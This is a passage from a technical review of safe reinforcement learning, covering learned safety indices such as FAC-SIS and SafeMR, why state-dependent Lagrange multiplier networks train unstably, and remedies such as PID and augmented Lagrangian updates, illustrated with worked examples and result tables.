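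φ = 0.3 + 0.3² − 0.9² + 1 = 0.58,

which is a warning. At this distance, the hand-made index is at or below zero only if the robot approaches at 0.42 m/s or less.

The warning helps only if the robot can act on it. If the robot brakes at b m/s², the index changes at a rate of 2 × 0.9 × 1 − b = 1.8 − b per second, so it stops rising only if b is at least 1.8. If the robot can brake at no more than 1 m/s², no action meets the condition, so the index is invalid at this state. The state is still safe, because the robot needs only 0.5 m to stop and has 0.6 m.

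Zhao and colleagues derive a rule for choosing the three numbers. With a top speed of v_max and a strongest braking of b, the index is valid if

n (σ + d_minⁿ + k v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ b / v_max.

For the hand-made index and a top speed of 1 m/s, the left side is 2.36, so the robot must be able to brake at 2.36 m/s². If it can brake at only 1 m/s², k must rise to about 4.4. The index then limits the robot's approach speed to 0.82 m/s at a distance of 2 m, although the robot could stop from that speed in 0.34 m. A valid index can thus be far stricter than safety requires, which is consistent with the small region of the barrier-constrained controller in the double-integrator test.

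The proof assumes that only one obstacle is critical at a time, that the robot can choose any acceleration and turning rate within its limits, and that time steps are negligibly short. Zhao and colleagues give a separate rule for longer steps. Their first rule also sets η to zero, so a robot that starts with φ above zero only has to keep φ from rising. With the hand-made index, a robot that holds φ at 0.58 from the state above enters the hazard after about 1.2 seconds. The guarantee does not cover this start, and Zhao and colleagues add a procedure that brings such robots back to safety in finite time.

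### The certificate loss

FAC-SIS does not ask the designer to find σ, n and k. It measures how far each step misses the condition,

e(s, a) = φ(s′) − max{φ(s) − η, 0},

and adjusts the index to reduce the loss

J(φ) = the average over states of max{0, e(s, π*(s))},

where π* is the best policy that satisfies the condition under the current index. If the index is valid, J is zero.

Zero loss alone does not guarantee safety. The constant index φ = −1 has zero loss because it never exceeds zero, but it gives no information about safety. The chosen formula rules out this constant index. If σ and k are positive and φ ≤ 0, a robot at exactly the minimum distance must be moving away.

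The policy and the multiplier network train on a Lagrangian like that of feasible actor-critic:

L(π, λ, φ) = the average over states of [ −V^π(s) + λ(s) e(s, π(s)) ].

An extra critic estimates e(s, a). This critic is much easier to learn than a cost critic because its target depends only on the current step and includes no estimate of later values. The one-step constraint also avoids two problems from earlier sections. Each constraint depends only on the action taken in its own state, so λ(s) is the right weight for that action. When the action leaves some margin, e is negative, so λ(s) can fall again.

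### When the two losses agree

Updating the index with J and the policy with L would mean solving two separate problems. Ma and colleagues connect them with a lemma. Suppose that training caps the multipliers at λ_max and has found the optimal policy π* and multiplier λ* for the current index. At every state with a safe action, complementary slackness makes λ*(s)e zero. At every other state the multiplier has risen to the cap. Therefore

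L(π*, λ*, φ) = λ_max J(φ) + Δ,

where Δ is the average of −V under π*. Ma and colleagues treat Δ as a constant and conclude that the index that minimises L also minimises J. One objective can then train all three parts:

minimise over φ, maximise over λ, minimise over π: L(π, λ, φ).

The lemma requires a cap above every finite optimal multiplier, but nobody knows those multipliers before training. If a state with a safe action needs a multiplier of 60 and the cap is 50, the policy still violates the condition at that state, and the index update changes the index even though it was already valid there. The paper's hyperparameter table gives no value for the cap.

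The lemma also holds only for the optimal policy and multiplier, which training reaches only approximately and late. Yang and colleagues write that infeasibility can come from a badly designed constraint or from a policy that has not yet learned to meet it. J is positive in both cases, so the algorithm may alter a good index when the policy is still poor.

The argument has another gap. Δ does not depend on φ directly, but π* does, because a stricter index forces a more cautious policy. For the robot that brakes at 1 m/s², the hand-made index is valid with both k = 4.4 and k = 8, so J is zero for both. From 2 m away, however, the robot may approach at 0.82 m/s with k = 4.4 but only 0.45 m/s with k = 8. If it earns reward for arriving quickly, L is lower at k = 4.4. The two losses therefore have different minimisers, contrary to the theorem that Ma and colleagues derive from the lemma.

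This may be an advantage because, among valid indices, optimizing L favours the one that reduces reward the least. The actual update does this by weighting the gradient of e at each state by λ(s), since a positive finite multiplier indicates a state where a looser index would allow more reward. This preference could also make the index too loose if λ_max is small compared with the rewards at stake.

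### Three update speeds

Like feasible actor-critic, FAC-SIS updates its components at different intervals, and it adds a slower update for the index. The critics update at every training step, the policy at every third, the multiplier network at every twelfth and the index at every 24th.

The convergence theorem requires the multiplier's learning rate to become negligible relative to the policy's, as in the theorem for reachability-constrained reinforcement learning. It also requires the index's learning rate to become negligible relative to the multiplier's. In the experiments, the policy's rate falls from 0.00003 to 0.000001, while the multiplier's stays at 0.000005. Allowing for the update intervals, the multiplier's rate therefore rises from about 4% of the policy's to 125%. The index's rate falls from 80% of the multiplier's to 10%.

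Even under its assumptions, the theorem guarantees only a locally optimal index. J can be above zero at a local optimum, in which case the index is not valid.

### Results in Safety Gym

Ma and colleagues tested FAC-SIS in six Safety Gym settings, with five seeds each. A robot either had to reach a goal or push an object to one. The obstacles were solid pillars or hazard areas that the robot could drive through, with sizes of 0.15 or 0.30. They compared five other methods:

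- TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, with the cost limit at zero;
- feasible actor-critic with the plain index φ₀;
- feasible actor-critic with the hand-made index.

FAC-SIS was the only method whose final policies had no violations in any setting. The plain index gave the worst safety results. The hand-made index worked with small obstacles but left some violations with obstacles of size 0.30. The three average-cost methods never reached zero violations. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the cost signal, which arrives only after a violation, so a policy that stops violating the constraint also stops receiving information about danger.

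FAC-SIS earned about as much reward as the other methods when pushing objects, and less when driving to a goal. The paper reports these comparisons as learning curves and gives no table of final returns.

"No prior knowledge" is also a generous description of the method. It needs no model of the dynamics and no controller, but the designer supplies the formula for the index, and training finds only the three numbers in it. The robot's sensors must provide the distance to each obstacle and its rate of change.

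### How valid is the learned index?

Ma and colleagues ran several validity checks and also trained feasible actor-critic with an index that meets the design rule of Zhao and colleagues. That index and the learned one both nearly eliminated violations of the one-step condition in Safety Gym, while the plain and hand-made indices continued to produce them.

The learned numbers can also be used in the design rule. The table uses a minimum distance of 0.3 m and a top speed of 1 m/s. The fifth column gives φ for the robot in the example, 0.9 m away and approaching at 1 m/s. The sixth gives the shortest distance at which the robot can stand still with φ ≤ 0.

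| Index | σ | n | k | φ in the example | Closest resting distance (m) | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.30 | No amount is enough |
| Hand-made | 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.36 |
| From the design rule | 0.04 | 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 2.13 |
| Learned | 0.096 | 1.149 | 0.782 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.49 |

At this speed, the learned index requires the least braking of the three indices that include the rate of change, and it lets the robot come much closer to a hazard than the hand-made index does. Both are desirable results of training.

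For a more direct check, Ma and colleagues built a simple environment with one hazard and a fixed goal. They simulated 100 runs with each index and counted a run as infeasible if it reached a state where no action met the condition.

| Index | Successful runs | Infeasible runs | Runs that entered the hazard | Average tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0 | 100 | 100 | not reported |
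| Hand-made | 70 | 30 | 0 | 3.528 |
| Initial, before training | 85 | 15 | 0 | 2.974 |
| Learned | 99 | 1 | 0 | 3.378 |
| From the design rule | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.456 |

Training the index removed almost all infeasible states. But no run with any of the last four indices entered the hazard, so the improvement in validity did not prevent a single collision here. The 30 infeasible runs with the hand-made index look like the robot with weak brakes: the index had no permitted action, and the robot was safe anyway. The initial index also tracked its target better than the learned one. (Elsewhere the paper says that training started from the hand-made index, yet the table lists the two separately with different results.)

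Ma and colleagues also divided the states and actions of this environment into a fine grid and tried every action in every state. The infeasible states overlapped slightly with the states the agent visited. The paper's definition requires a safe action at every state, so the learned index is not quite valid. It is nearly valid on the states sampled in training, but this may not hold for a robot that starts elsewhere.

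They compared the region φ ≤ 0 with the largest region that any controller can keep safe, which they computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. For three heading angles, the learned region lay inside the largest one but was smaller. The hand-made region included some states from which a collision was unavoidable.

### Earlier and parallel versions

Some of the same researchers had already put a one-step condition into reinforcement learning with a known model. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function*, deal with the delay between force and position by comparing states m steps apart:

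h(s_{t+m}) ≤ (1 − α)ᵐ h(s_t).

With m = 3 and α = 0.3, as in the driving experiment, a car with a margin of 10 must still have at least 3.4 after three steps. Because the model predicts these steps, the method needs no critic for the constraint. It also has no multiplier network. Each policy update solves the same kind of small dual problem as the 2019 method of Duan and colleagues, and if that problem has no solution, the update only reduces the violation.

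They tested this on a simulated car crossing a busy intersection, with up to 2 million interactions.

| Method | Violation distance per episode | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition, α adjusted in training | 0.169 | −1.052 |
| Barrier condition, fixed α | 0.374 | −0.769 |
| Same model, limit on each of 10 predicted steps | 0.493 | −0.785 |
| CPO, no model | 0.646 | −0.735 |

The fixed barrier condition cut violations by 24% relative to the ten-step version at about the same return. Adjusting α cut them by 66% but lowered the return noticeably. None of the methods eliminated violations, and the algorithm does not check whether the barrier function is valid. FAC-SIS addresses that gap and does not use a model, but it has to train a multiplier network.

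*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests a multiplier network without a learned index. Its method, safe set actor-critic, fixes the index with the design rule and otherwise trains almost the same networks as FAC-SIS. In four Safety Gym settings, the final policies had no violations, although some occurred early in training, and the return was below that of the less safe baselines. Safe set actor-critic earned similar rewards to the method of Zhao and colleagues, which leaves the policy unchanged and replaces each unsafe action with a nearby safe one found by querying a simulator. So where a designer can apply the rule, a multiplier network with a fixed index is already enough to train a final policy with no violations. The argument for FAC-SIS therefore depends on tasks where no such rule exists, but its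 published tests all involve collision avoidance, where the rule applies.

### Making the index less cautious

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization*, argue that FAC-SIS produces over-cautious indices because it cares only about validity. Their method, SafeMR, keeps the multiplier network and the outer loop but adds a penalty on the size of the index,

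a (σ + d_min)ⁿ + b k,

with a and b positive. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the region it marked as unsafe was smaller than that of FAC-SIS and still covered the true unsafe region.

| Safety Gym setting | SafeMR return | Best other method without violations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillars 0.15, goal | 10.034 | 9.286 | 8% |
| Pillars 0.30, goal | 8.802 | 6.921 | 27% |
| Hazards 0.15, push | 1.639 | 1.020 | 61% |
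| Hazards 0.30, push | 1.203 | 0.871 | 38% |

The paper lists the first gain as 10.2%, which does not match the returns it reports. The averages are over five seeds, but the table does not show the spread between them.

Zheng and colleagues say they need the penalty because the reward has no gradient with respect to the index. The example with k = 4.4 and k = 8 suggests that the finite multipliers in the FAC-SIS update do provide such a gradient, but it may be too weak in practice because states at the cap dominate the update while the index is still invalid. Too large a penalty would also make the index invalid, since under the design rule a smaller k requires the robot to have stronger brakes. They tried three settings of a and b in one task, and all kept violations at zero. They also acknowledge that the penalty rules out a convergence proof like the one for FAC-SIS.

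### Certificates since 2024

Later work has mostly addressed one half of the problem at a time. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on motion planning for self-driving cars, comes closest to the FAC-SIS combination. It adds a multiplier network to PPO and trains it on changes in a safety index. It also treats any multiplier above a chosen threshold as infinite, and so as a sign of danger, which brings back the difficulty of choosing that threshold.

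Some methods use a model to prove that a certificate is valid instead of relying on samples. *Real-time Safety Index Adaptation for Parameter-varying Systems via Determinant Gradient Ascend* (2024) has the same requirement as FAC-SIS, that a safe action exist at every state where φ ≥ 0, which amounts to infinitely many constraints. It proves algebraically that the set of counterexamples is empty. FAC-SIS instead uses a multiplier network and samples, which requires no model but cannot rule out a counterexample between the samples.

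*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) combines the two approaches for a related problem, keeping a system near a target. It trains the policy and the certificate together by penalising violations at sampled states, without a multiplier for each state, and uses formal verification to check the result. The certificate may rise for a few steps as long as it falls over a longer stretch. This makes the condition easier to meet, but it also lets the system temporarily leave the certified region, which is unacceptable when the constraint is to avoid collisions.

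## Why multiplier networks are unstable to train

Feasible actor-critic, its reachability-constrained successor and FAC-SIS all train the multiplier network by gradient ascent on the violation. Ma and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that feasible actor-critic oscillates and is sensitive to these updates, and they attributed this to dual ascent in general. Zhang and colleagues agree that dual ascent is unstable even with a single multiplier, but argue that a network makes it worse. Several mechanisms could explain the instability, and experiments have isolated only a few of them.

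### Lag and overshoot

Dual ascent adds up violations, so the multiplier reflects how past policies behaved. It keeps rising while any violation remains, even if it is already high enough that the policy would become safe after adapting to it.

The earlier examples did not show this problem because the policy adapted fully before each multiplier update. In the one-step example at s = 0, the reward is −(u − 3)², the cost is u and the limit is 2, so the correct solution is u = 2 with λ = 2. Suppose the policy now takes only one gradient step, with a step size of 0.1, before each multiplier update, and the multiplier has a step size of 0.5.

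| Update | Cost (limit 2) | λ (correct value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2.62 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 2.71 |
| 16 | 1.81 | 2.28 |

The multiplier passes its correct value at the fifth update but keeps rising until update 10 because the cost is still well above the limit. The cost then falls below the limit to 1.81, so the policy earns less reward than it could, and the oscillations die out after that.

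*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* explains the swings with an equation that John Platt and Alan Barr derived in 1988. Let x be the policy parameters, f the loss and g the violation, and let a dot mark a rate of change during training. For small steps and a scalar multiplier,

ẍ + Aẋ + α g(x) ∇g(x) = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The violation pulls the policy back towards the limit, and the curvature of the loss and the constraint acts as friction. In the example, the excess cost e = u − 2 follows ë + 2ė + αe = 0, where α is the multiplier's step size divided by the policy's. The cost oscillates when α is above 1, and here α is 5. If the loss and the constraint were linear, there would be no friction and the oscillations would never die out, though a faster multiplier would make them smaller and quicker.

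Experiments in the same paper give good evidence that lag causes scalar multipliers to oscillate. Training with a scalar multiplier produced oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks, and the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Raising the multiplier's learning rate made the swings smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but the return fell because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Adding a term that responds to the current violation, with the rest of the algorithm unchanged, damped the oscillations at every learning rate tested.

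*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same diagnosis and adds that the controlled system also changes, because the same multiplier leads to a different cost as the policy learns. Starting from an unsafe policy makes the lag worse. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the running sum then grows quickly if the limit is tight.

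A multiplier network has this problem at every state. The problem should be worst at states that rarely appear in the batches, since the policy can change a lot between updates to their multipliers.

### How a weight update spreads across states

With a network, dual ascent does not change λ(x) directly. It changes the weights w, and every output changes with them. Write g(x) for the violation at state x and ∇λ(x) for the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. The update is

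w ← w + α × the average over sampled states x′ of g(x′) ∇λ(x′).

For a small step, the output at x changes by ∇λ(x) times the change in the weights, so

change in λ(x) ≈ α × the average over x′ of K(x, x′) g(x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇λ(x) · ∇λ(x′).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step at one input changes the output at another. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same derivation for networks that estimate reward.

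With separate multipliers, K(x, x′) = 0 for any two different states, so each multiplier's update depends only on the violation at its own state. With a single scalar multiplier, K = 1 for every pair, so the update depends only on the average violation. A multiplier network falls between these two cases, at a point nobody sets deliberately.

The smallest useful example is a linear function, λ(x) = w₀ + w₁x. Its gradient is (1, x), so K(x, x′) = 1 + xx′. Suppose half the states in a batch are at x = 0, where the policy is safe and the violation is −0.1, and half are at x = 1, where the violation is +1. (Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit to 0.1 in their experiments, so no state there can have more slack than 0.1.) The update changes w₀ by α(−0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.45α and w₁ by α(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5α.

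| State | Violation | Change with separate multipliers | Change with the linear function |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −0.1 | −0.05α | +0.45α |
| x = 1 | +1 | +0.5α | +0.95α |
| x = 2 | not sampled | 0 | +1.45α |

The multiplier at the safe state should fall, but it rises by 0.45α. The largest increase is at x = 2, which is not in the batch. In this way, a network can penalise safe states near a hazard.

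The kernel also gives states different step sizes. In the linear function, K(x, x) is 1 at x = 0 and 101 at x = 10, so a violation at x = 10 changes its own multiplier 101 times as much as the same violation at x = 0. A softplus output multiplies the kernel by 1 − e^(−λ) for each of the two states, so this factor is squared when a state responds to its own violation. That response is about 9,000 times weaker at λ = 0.01 than at λ = 3. A multiplier that has fallen close to zero during a safe period therefore reacts very slowly to a new violation, which adds to the lag.

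This kind of spread occurs in deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of actions. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) reports that a state's estimated value typically changes even when the state is not in the training batch. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) identifies this spread as a root cause of divergence.

An update at one state can change a network's output at other states, and multiplier networks are less protected against this than value networks. When an update elsewhere pushes a value estimate too high, the error at that state changes by the same amount, and the next visit corrects it. The violation g(x) does not depend directly on λ(x), so a multiplier that is too high is not corrected until the policy has become more cautious and the cost has fallen. Even then, with a limit of 0.1, the downward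 pull is at most 0.1.

The kernel formula holds for any small step, but it cannot predict a whole training run because K changes with the weights. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) notes that the usual kernel theory assumes gradients computed on the full dataset, while reinforcement learning uses batches.

### Training curves and an ablation

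Zhang and colleagues compared methods on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five seeds each. All the Lagrangian methods were built on soft actor-critic. The plain multiplier network, their version of feasible actor-critic, oscillated strongly, which lowered its final return. They single out the curves from a circling task and a swimming robot with a speed limit.

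These curves do not show that the multiplier network causes the instability. The scalar-multiplier version also had pronounced oscillations, and Zhang and colleagues report no measure of their size for comparing the two. In 2019, Bohez and colleagues found that a state-dependent multiplier made their walking robot's training steadier than a scalar one did. The comparison with the stabilised network doesn't isolate the cause either, because that method changes both the policy loss and the multiplier update.

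In a separate ablation, Zhang and colleagues changed only the multiplier update in their stabilised method, switching the multiplier network back to gradient ascent. Training oscillated more, and both cost and return were worse. This is the clearest evidence that how a multiplier network is trained matters separately from the lag. The ablation does not measure how far each update spreads across states, and some spread remains even in the better version because both versions share weights.

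### Forgetting penalties that are still needed

Zhang and colleagues argue that a multiplier network loses its penalties for hazardous states when those states stop appearing in its training samples. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen because the network uses the same weights for all states.

Suppose the linear function is λ(x) = 2 + 2x, which gives 2 at the safe state, x = 0, and 4 at the hazard, x = 1. The policy now avoids the hazard, so every sample comes from x = 0, where the violation is −0.1. With a step size of 0.1, each update lowers both multipliers by 0.01. After 200 updates, the safe state's multiplier is zero, as it should be, but the hazard's has dropped from 4 to 2, whereas a separate multiplier at x = 1 would still be 4.

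The hazard's multiplier can fall even while the hazard is still in the batch and the policy violates the limit there. If 1% of the samples come from x = 1, with a violation of +1, and the rest from x = 0, then λ(1) changes by

α(0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.01 × 2) = −0.079α.

In this example λ(1) rises only if hazardous samples make up more than 4.8% of the batch, and λ(0) also rises once they exceed 9.1%. Training can therefore cycle. A safe policy makes hazardous samples rare, so the penalty at the hazard decays. The policy then returns to the hazard, hazardous samples become common again, and the penalty rises everywhere, including where it isn't needed.

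A large replay buffer slows this cycle by keeping old samples. Zhang and colleagues used a buffer of 2 million transitions in runs of 4 million steps, so hazardous states from the start of training stayed available for the first half of each run. They did not vary the buffer size or track the multipliers at a fixed set of hazardous states during training, either of which would show whether forgetting occurs. Forgetting is therefore plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it yet.

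### Infeasible states and shared weights

At an infeasible state the violation never ends, so a separate multiplier for that state would grow without bound. In a network, that growth also spreads to the multipliers at other states. If x = 1 in the two-state batch were infeasible, with its violation stuck at +1, λ(0) would rise by at least 0.45α at every update, even though the policy is safe at x = 0.

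The lower the cost limit, the less each safe state can offset an unsafe one. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 per bad step, a cost value can be at most 100. Under a limit of 10, the worst possible violation is 90 and the largest slack is 10, so nine perfectly safe states can offset one worst-case state if K is the same for every pair. Under a limit of 0.1, offsetting it takes 999 safe states. Both the 2021 and the 2026 experiments used batches of 256 states, so at the lower limit a single worst-case state outweighs the rest of the batch, even if all the others are perfectly safe.

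*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large multiplier can make policy updates large enough to destabilise learning. In a multiplier network, one infeasible state can produce such an update, which can also disrupt the policy at other states because all states share the policy's weights.

Existing results are consistent with this explanation. Feasible actor-critic's multipliers grew very large when Ganai and colleagues set its cost limit to zero, while training was steady for the 2019 walking robot, which had few infeasible states. But none of these studies tested the explanation directly by training the same network with and without infeasible states in the batches.

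### Errors in the cost critic

The violation in the multiplier update is usually estimated by the cost critic, as in the algorithm of Ma and colleagues, so the multiplier accumulates the critic's errors. When the cost limit is low, the multiplier is slow to come back down after even a brief overestimate.

The critic also adds a delay, because its targets come from a slowly updated copy of its network. In feasible actor-critic, this copy moves only 39% of the way to a new estimate in 100 training steps, even if the critic adapts at once. In the obstacle tasks, the multiplier network updates about eight times during those steps, partly based on the old policy's behavior.

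In the master's thesis *State-wise Safety in Autonomous Driving via Lagrangian-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology, 2025), Seo attributes the instability of feasible actor-critic to inaccurate cost estimates. Seo's alternative adds a multiplier network to PPO and trains it on the cost observed at each step. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, costs fluctuated strongly under feasible actor-critic but fell steadily under Seo's method and PPO-Lagrangian. All three reached similar returns.

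This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the critic, because the PPO methods also use a different base algorithm and only fresh data, and Seo's network limits the cost of the current step, not the sum of future costs. Seo also suspects the bonus for random behaviour in soft actor-critic, which can work against the safety penalty. In runs of feasible actor-critic with a fixed temperature of 0.001, the return rose for about 200 training epochs and then declined towards zero. Seo used a temperature of 0.00001 in the later comparisons.

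### Sensitivity to the learning rate and the starting value

Seo also varied the learning rate and last-layer bias of the new method's multiplier network, one at a time, in a task where a simple robot moves to a goal. The network ends in a softplus, so a bias of 20 makes the initial multipliers about 20 in every state.

| Setting | Result over 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Bias 0 | Return rises for about 300 epochs as if there were no constraint, then falls |
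| Bias 20 | High, stable return and lower cost than with bias 0 |
| Bias 40 or 60 | Policy settles early on overly cautious behaviour |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | Stable |
| Learning rate 0.003 | Return falls from about epoch 400 as the multiplier grows from about 200 to 500 |
| Learning rate 0.03 | Multiplier grows fast and varies widely, and return ends near zero |

The runs with biases of 0 and 20 ended with similar multipliers, but the run with a bias of 0 had higher costs. The final policy therefore depended on how the multipliers changed during training, not just on their final values. Seo suggests that the policy had already learned behavior that later penalties could not easily change.

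The learning-rate results resemble those for scalar multipliers, where a fast multiplier also reduced the return. Training is stable only when the multiplier's learning rate equals the policy's, whereas convergence proofs require the multiplier to learn much more slowly. These tests show that the settings affect training, but not why.

The thesis also contains some evidence that penalties spread between states. At test time, the network's output rose as the robot approached a hazard. The network trained only on the cost of the current step, which is zero until the robot enters a hazard, so the higher output outside it must have come from training at other states. The spread was useful here because it gave early warning of the hazard.

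The best settings did not carry over between tasks. A bias of 20 made training unstable when the car had to press buttons among more obstacles, so Seo set it back to zero. Feasible actor-critic also needed a bias of zero, because larger initial values destabilised it in preliminary runs.

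## Methods for stabilising multiplier networks

Seo found a workable learning rate and starting value for a multiplier network by trial, but the starting value did not work for the next task. Most published multiplier networks depend on such settings, which limit how fast, how far or how early the multipliers move. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed a different update rule, the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM).

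### Slower, capped and clipped updates

The simplest method is to update the multipliers less often than the policy. Ma and colleagues trained the policy three times for each multiplier update, and Zhang and colleagues trained it 200 times. This gives the policy time to respond before the penalty changes again, which reduces the lag described in the previous section. In that section's example, the cost oscillated around its limit when the multiplier's step size was five times the policy's. Reducing the multiplier's step size to half the policy's removes the oscillation, but a small remaining violation then takes about 24 updates to halve.

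Shrinking the learning rate during training reduces the effect of noise. At a constant rate, random errors in each batch keep the multipliers moving around the solution. A shrinking rate lets them settle, though not necessarily at the solution, because a network that is still oscillating when the rate becomes small stops wherever it is in the cycle.

Capping the multiplier stops it from growing without bound at infeasible states. In FAC-SIS, Ma and colleagues keep all multipliers between 0 and a maximum λ_max. A low cap also weakens the constraint at feasible states. In the one-step example, the start s = 1 needs a multiplier of 4. With a cap of 3, the agent picks u = 1.5 and its cost is 2.5, above the limit of 2. In *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023) saw this tradeoff in an earlier method with a scalar multiplier, where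 the cap stopped the oscillation but made it harder to meet the limit.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps a scalar multiplier by testing fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 and taking the largest one up to which the return stays above 75% of the unpenalised return. The caps range from 1 in a simple grid task to 30 in two robot tasks, so a cap from one task may not work in another. The rule also doesn't transfer well to a multiplier network, because testing constant multipliers does not show the largest multiplier needed across the feasible states.

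Gradient clipping limits the size of a single update. Ma and colleagues scale any gradient with norm above 1 down to norm 1 before they apply the learning rate. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports the kind of failure that clipping is meant to prevent. In a driving task, the multipliers of two methods with scalar multipliers grew quickly after violations and scaled up the policy gradient, which led to exploding gradients and large swings in the critic's loss. The experiment used only one random seed per method.

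Clipping a gradient by its norm shortens it without changing its direction. If one infeasible state contributes 400 times as much to the gradient as each other state, the clipped update still depends mostly on that state. Bohez and colleagues (2019) divide each state's objective by 1 + λ(s), which is more selective because it reduces a state's weight more when its multiplier is larger.

Ma and colleagues also delay training the multiplier network until the cost approaches its limit, so that an untrained cost critic cannot push the multipliers down. This helps only at the start of training, and the policy first learns under an almost fixed penalty. Seo's run with low starting multipliers showed that this is risky if the penalty is small.

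None of these devices changes how an update at one state spreads to others.

### Remedies designed for a single multiplier

PID control, a standard method in engineering, computes the multiplier from three terms. With δ for the current violation, it is

λ = K_p δ + K_i × (the sum of past violations) + K_d × (the recent change in δ),

cut off at zero. The designer chooses the three gains K_p, K_i and K_d. Ordinary dual ascent corresponds to the middle term alone, as *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* points out. The first term reacts to a violation at once, and the third reacts while the violation is still growing.

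Each PID gain can be set too high or too low. According to the benchmark paper *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a large K_p makes the multiplier oscillate and a small K_p makes it slow to adjust. A large K_d amplifies noise, and a large K_i makes the multiplier overreact to old errors. Zhang and colleagues write that PID control often fails to beat plain gradient ascent in practice, citing *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025).

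*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* replaces the sum of past violations, which can grow too fast under a tight limit, with a weighted average in which old violations fade. Once training settles, this average equals the current violation δ, so the multiplier is λ = (K_p + K_i)δ. With K_p + K_i = 10, the multiplier can stay at 2 only if the policy keeps violating the limit by 0.2. An ordinary sum avoids this problem because it stays positive after the violations stop.

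PID control would be harder to implement for state-dependent multipliers than for a scalar one. The proportional term needs only the current violation at a state, but the derivative term also needs the violation at that state under an earlier policy. In a continuous space, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. An older copy of the cost critic could estimate the earlier violation, but the difference between two learned estimates is noisy, and a scalar controller reduces that noise by averaging over a batch.

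The other main scalar remedy is the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a quadratic penalty on the constraint violation to the objective. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives* (2011) used it for average constraints, and Dai and colleagues combined it with PPO in APPO. After each policy update, APPO sets the multiplier to max(λ + σφ, 0), where φ is the violation of the average limit and σ sets the size of the penalty.

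Dai and colleagues tested APPO on eight simulated tasks. In Point-Goal, with a cost limit of 25, APPO achieved a return of 23.6 at a cost of 24.3, while the plain Lagrangian method achieved 16.2 at a cost of 22.2. In Car-Goal, both methods had a return of 28.1. The learning curves for a running robot show the plain method's multiplier lagging behind the cost, while APPO's cost settles close to the limit.

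APPO's update can set a scalar multiplier exactly to its new value. A multiplier network can only approach its new values by changing weights that all states share, so using the update with a network requires a further step to fit the network to those values.

Two recent methods keep the multiplier scalar. *SGPC* (2026) adds a constraint to the policy update of off-policy methods, which could in principle be combined with a multiplier network. In *EigenSafe* (2025), the theory calls for a multiplier that depends on both state and action, but the implementation uses a scalar because, according to the paper, a more expressive multiplier was not critical and the scalar grew large enough to enforce the constraints.

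### A quadratic penalty at every state

ALaM applies the augmented Lagrangian to a pointwise constraint F(s) ≤ 0, where F is a feasibility function of the current policy, such as its cost value. It first turns the inequality into an equation with a slack function p(s) ≥ 0:

F(s) + p(s) = 0.

If F(s) = −3, a slack of 3 solves the equation. If F(s) is positive, no allowed slack does. The augmented Lagrangian is then

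L = −J(π) + the average over s of [ λ(s)(F(s) + p(s)) + (ρ/2)(F(s) + p(s))² ],

where ρ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The training algorithm doesn't need a network for p, because for any F the best slack has a formula, p(s) = max{−λ(s)/ρ − F(s), 0}. Substituting it gives, at each state,

(1/2ρ) [ max{0, λ(s) + ρF(s)}² − λ(s)² ].

The derivative of this expression with respect to F(s) is max{0, λ(s) + ρF(s)}. The policy update weights the cost at s by this effective multiplier instead of by λ(s). In PID control terms, λ(s) is the integral term and ρF(s) is the proportional term. For example, if λ = 1 and ρ = 5 at a state and its violation jumps to 2, its effective multiplier rises to 11 before λ is updated.

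When the policy has minimised L, its optimality condition has the same form as the stationarity condition of the original problem, with the effective multiplier in place of λ(s). Zhang and colleagues therefore take the effective multiplier as the new value:

λ_target(s) = max{λ(s) + ρF(s), 0}.

The one-step example at s = 0, where the limit and the correct multiplier are both 2, shows the benefit. In each round of the table, both methods find the best action for the current multiplier, then update the multiplier. Both start from λ = 0 and use a multiplier step of 5, but only the second has the quadratic penalty.

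| Round | Cost, plain dual ascent | λ afterwards | Cost, augmented | λ afterwards |
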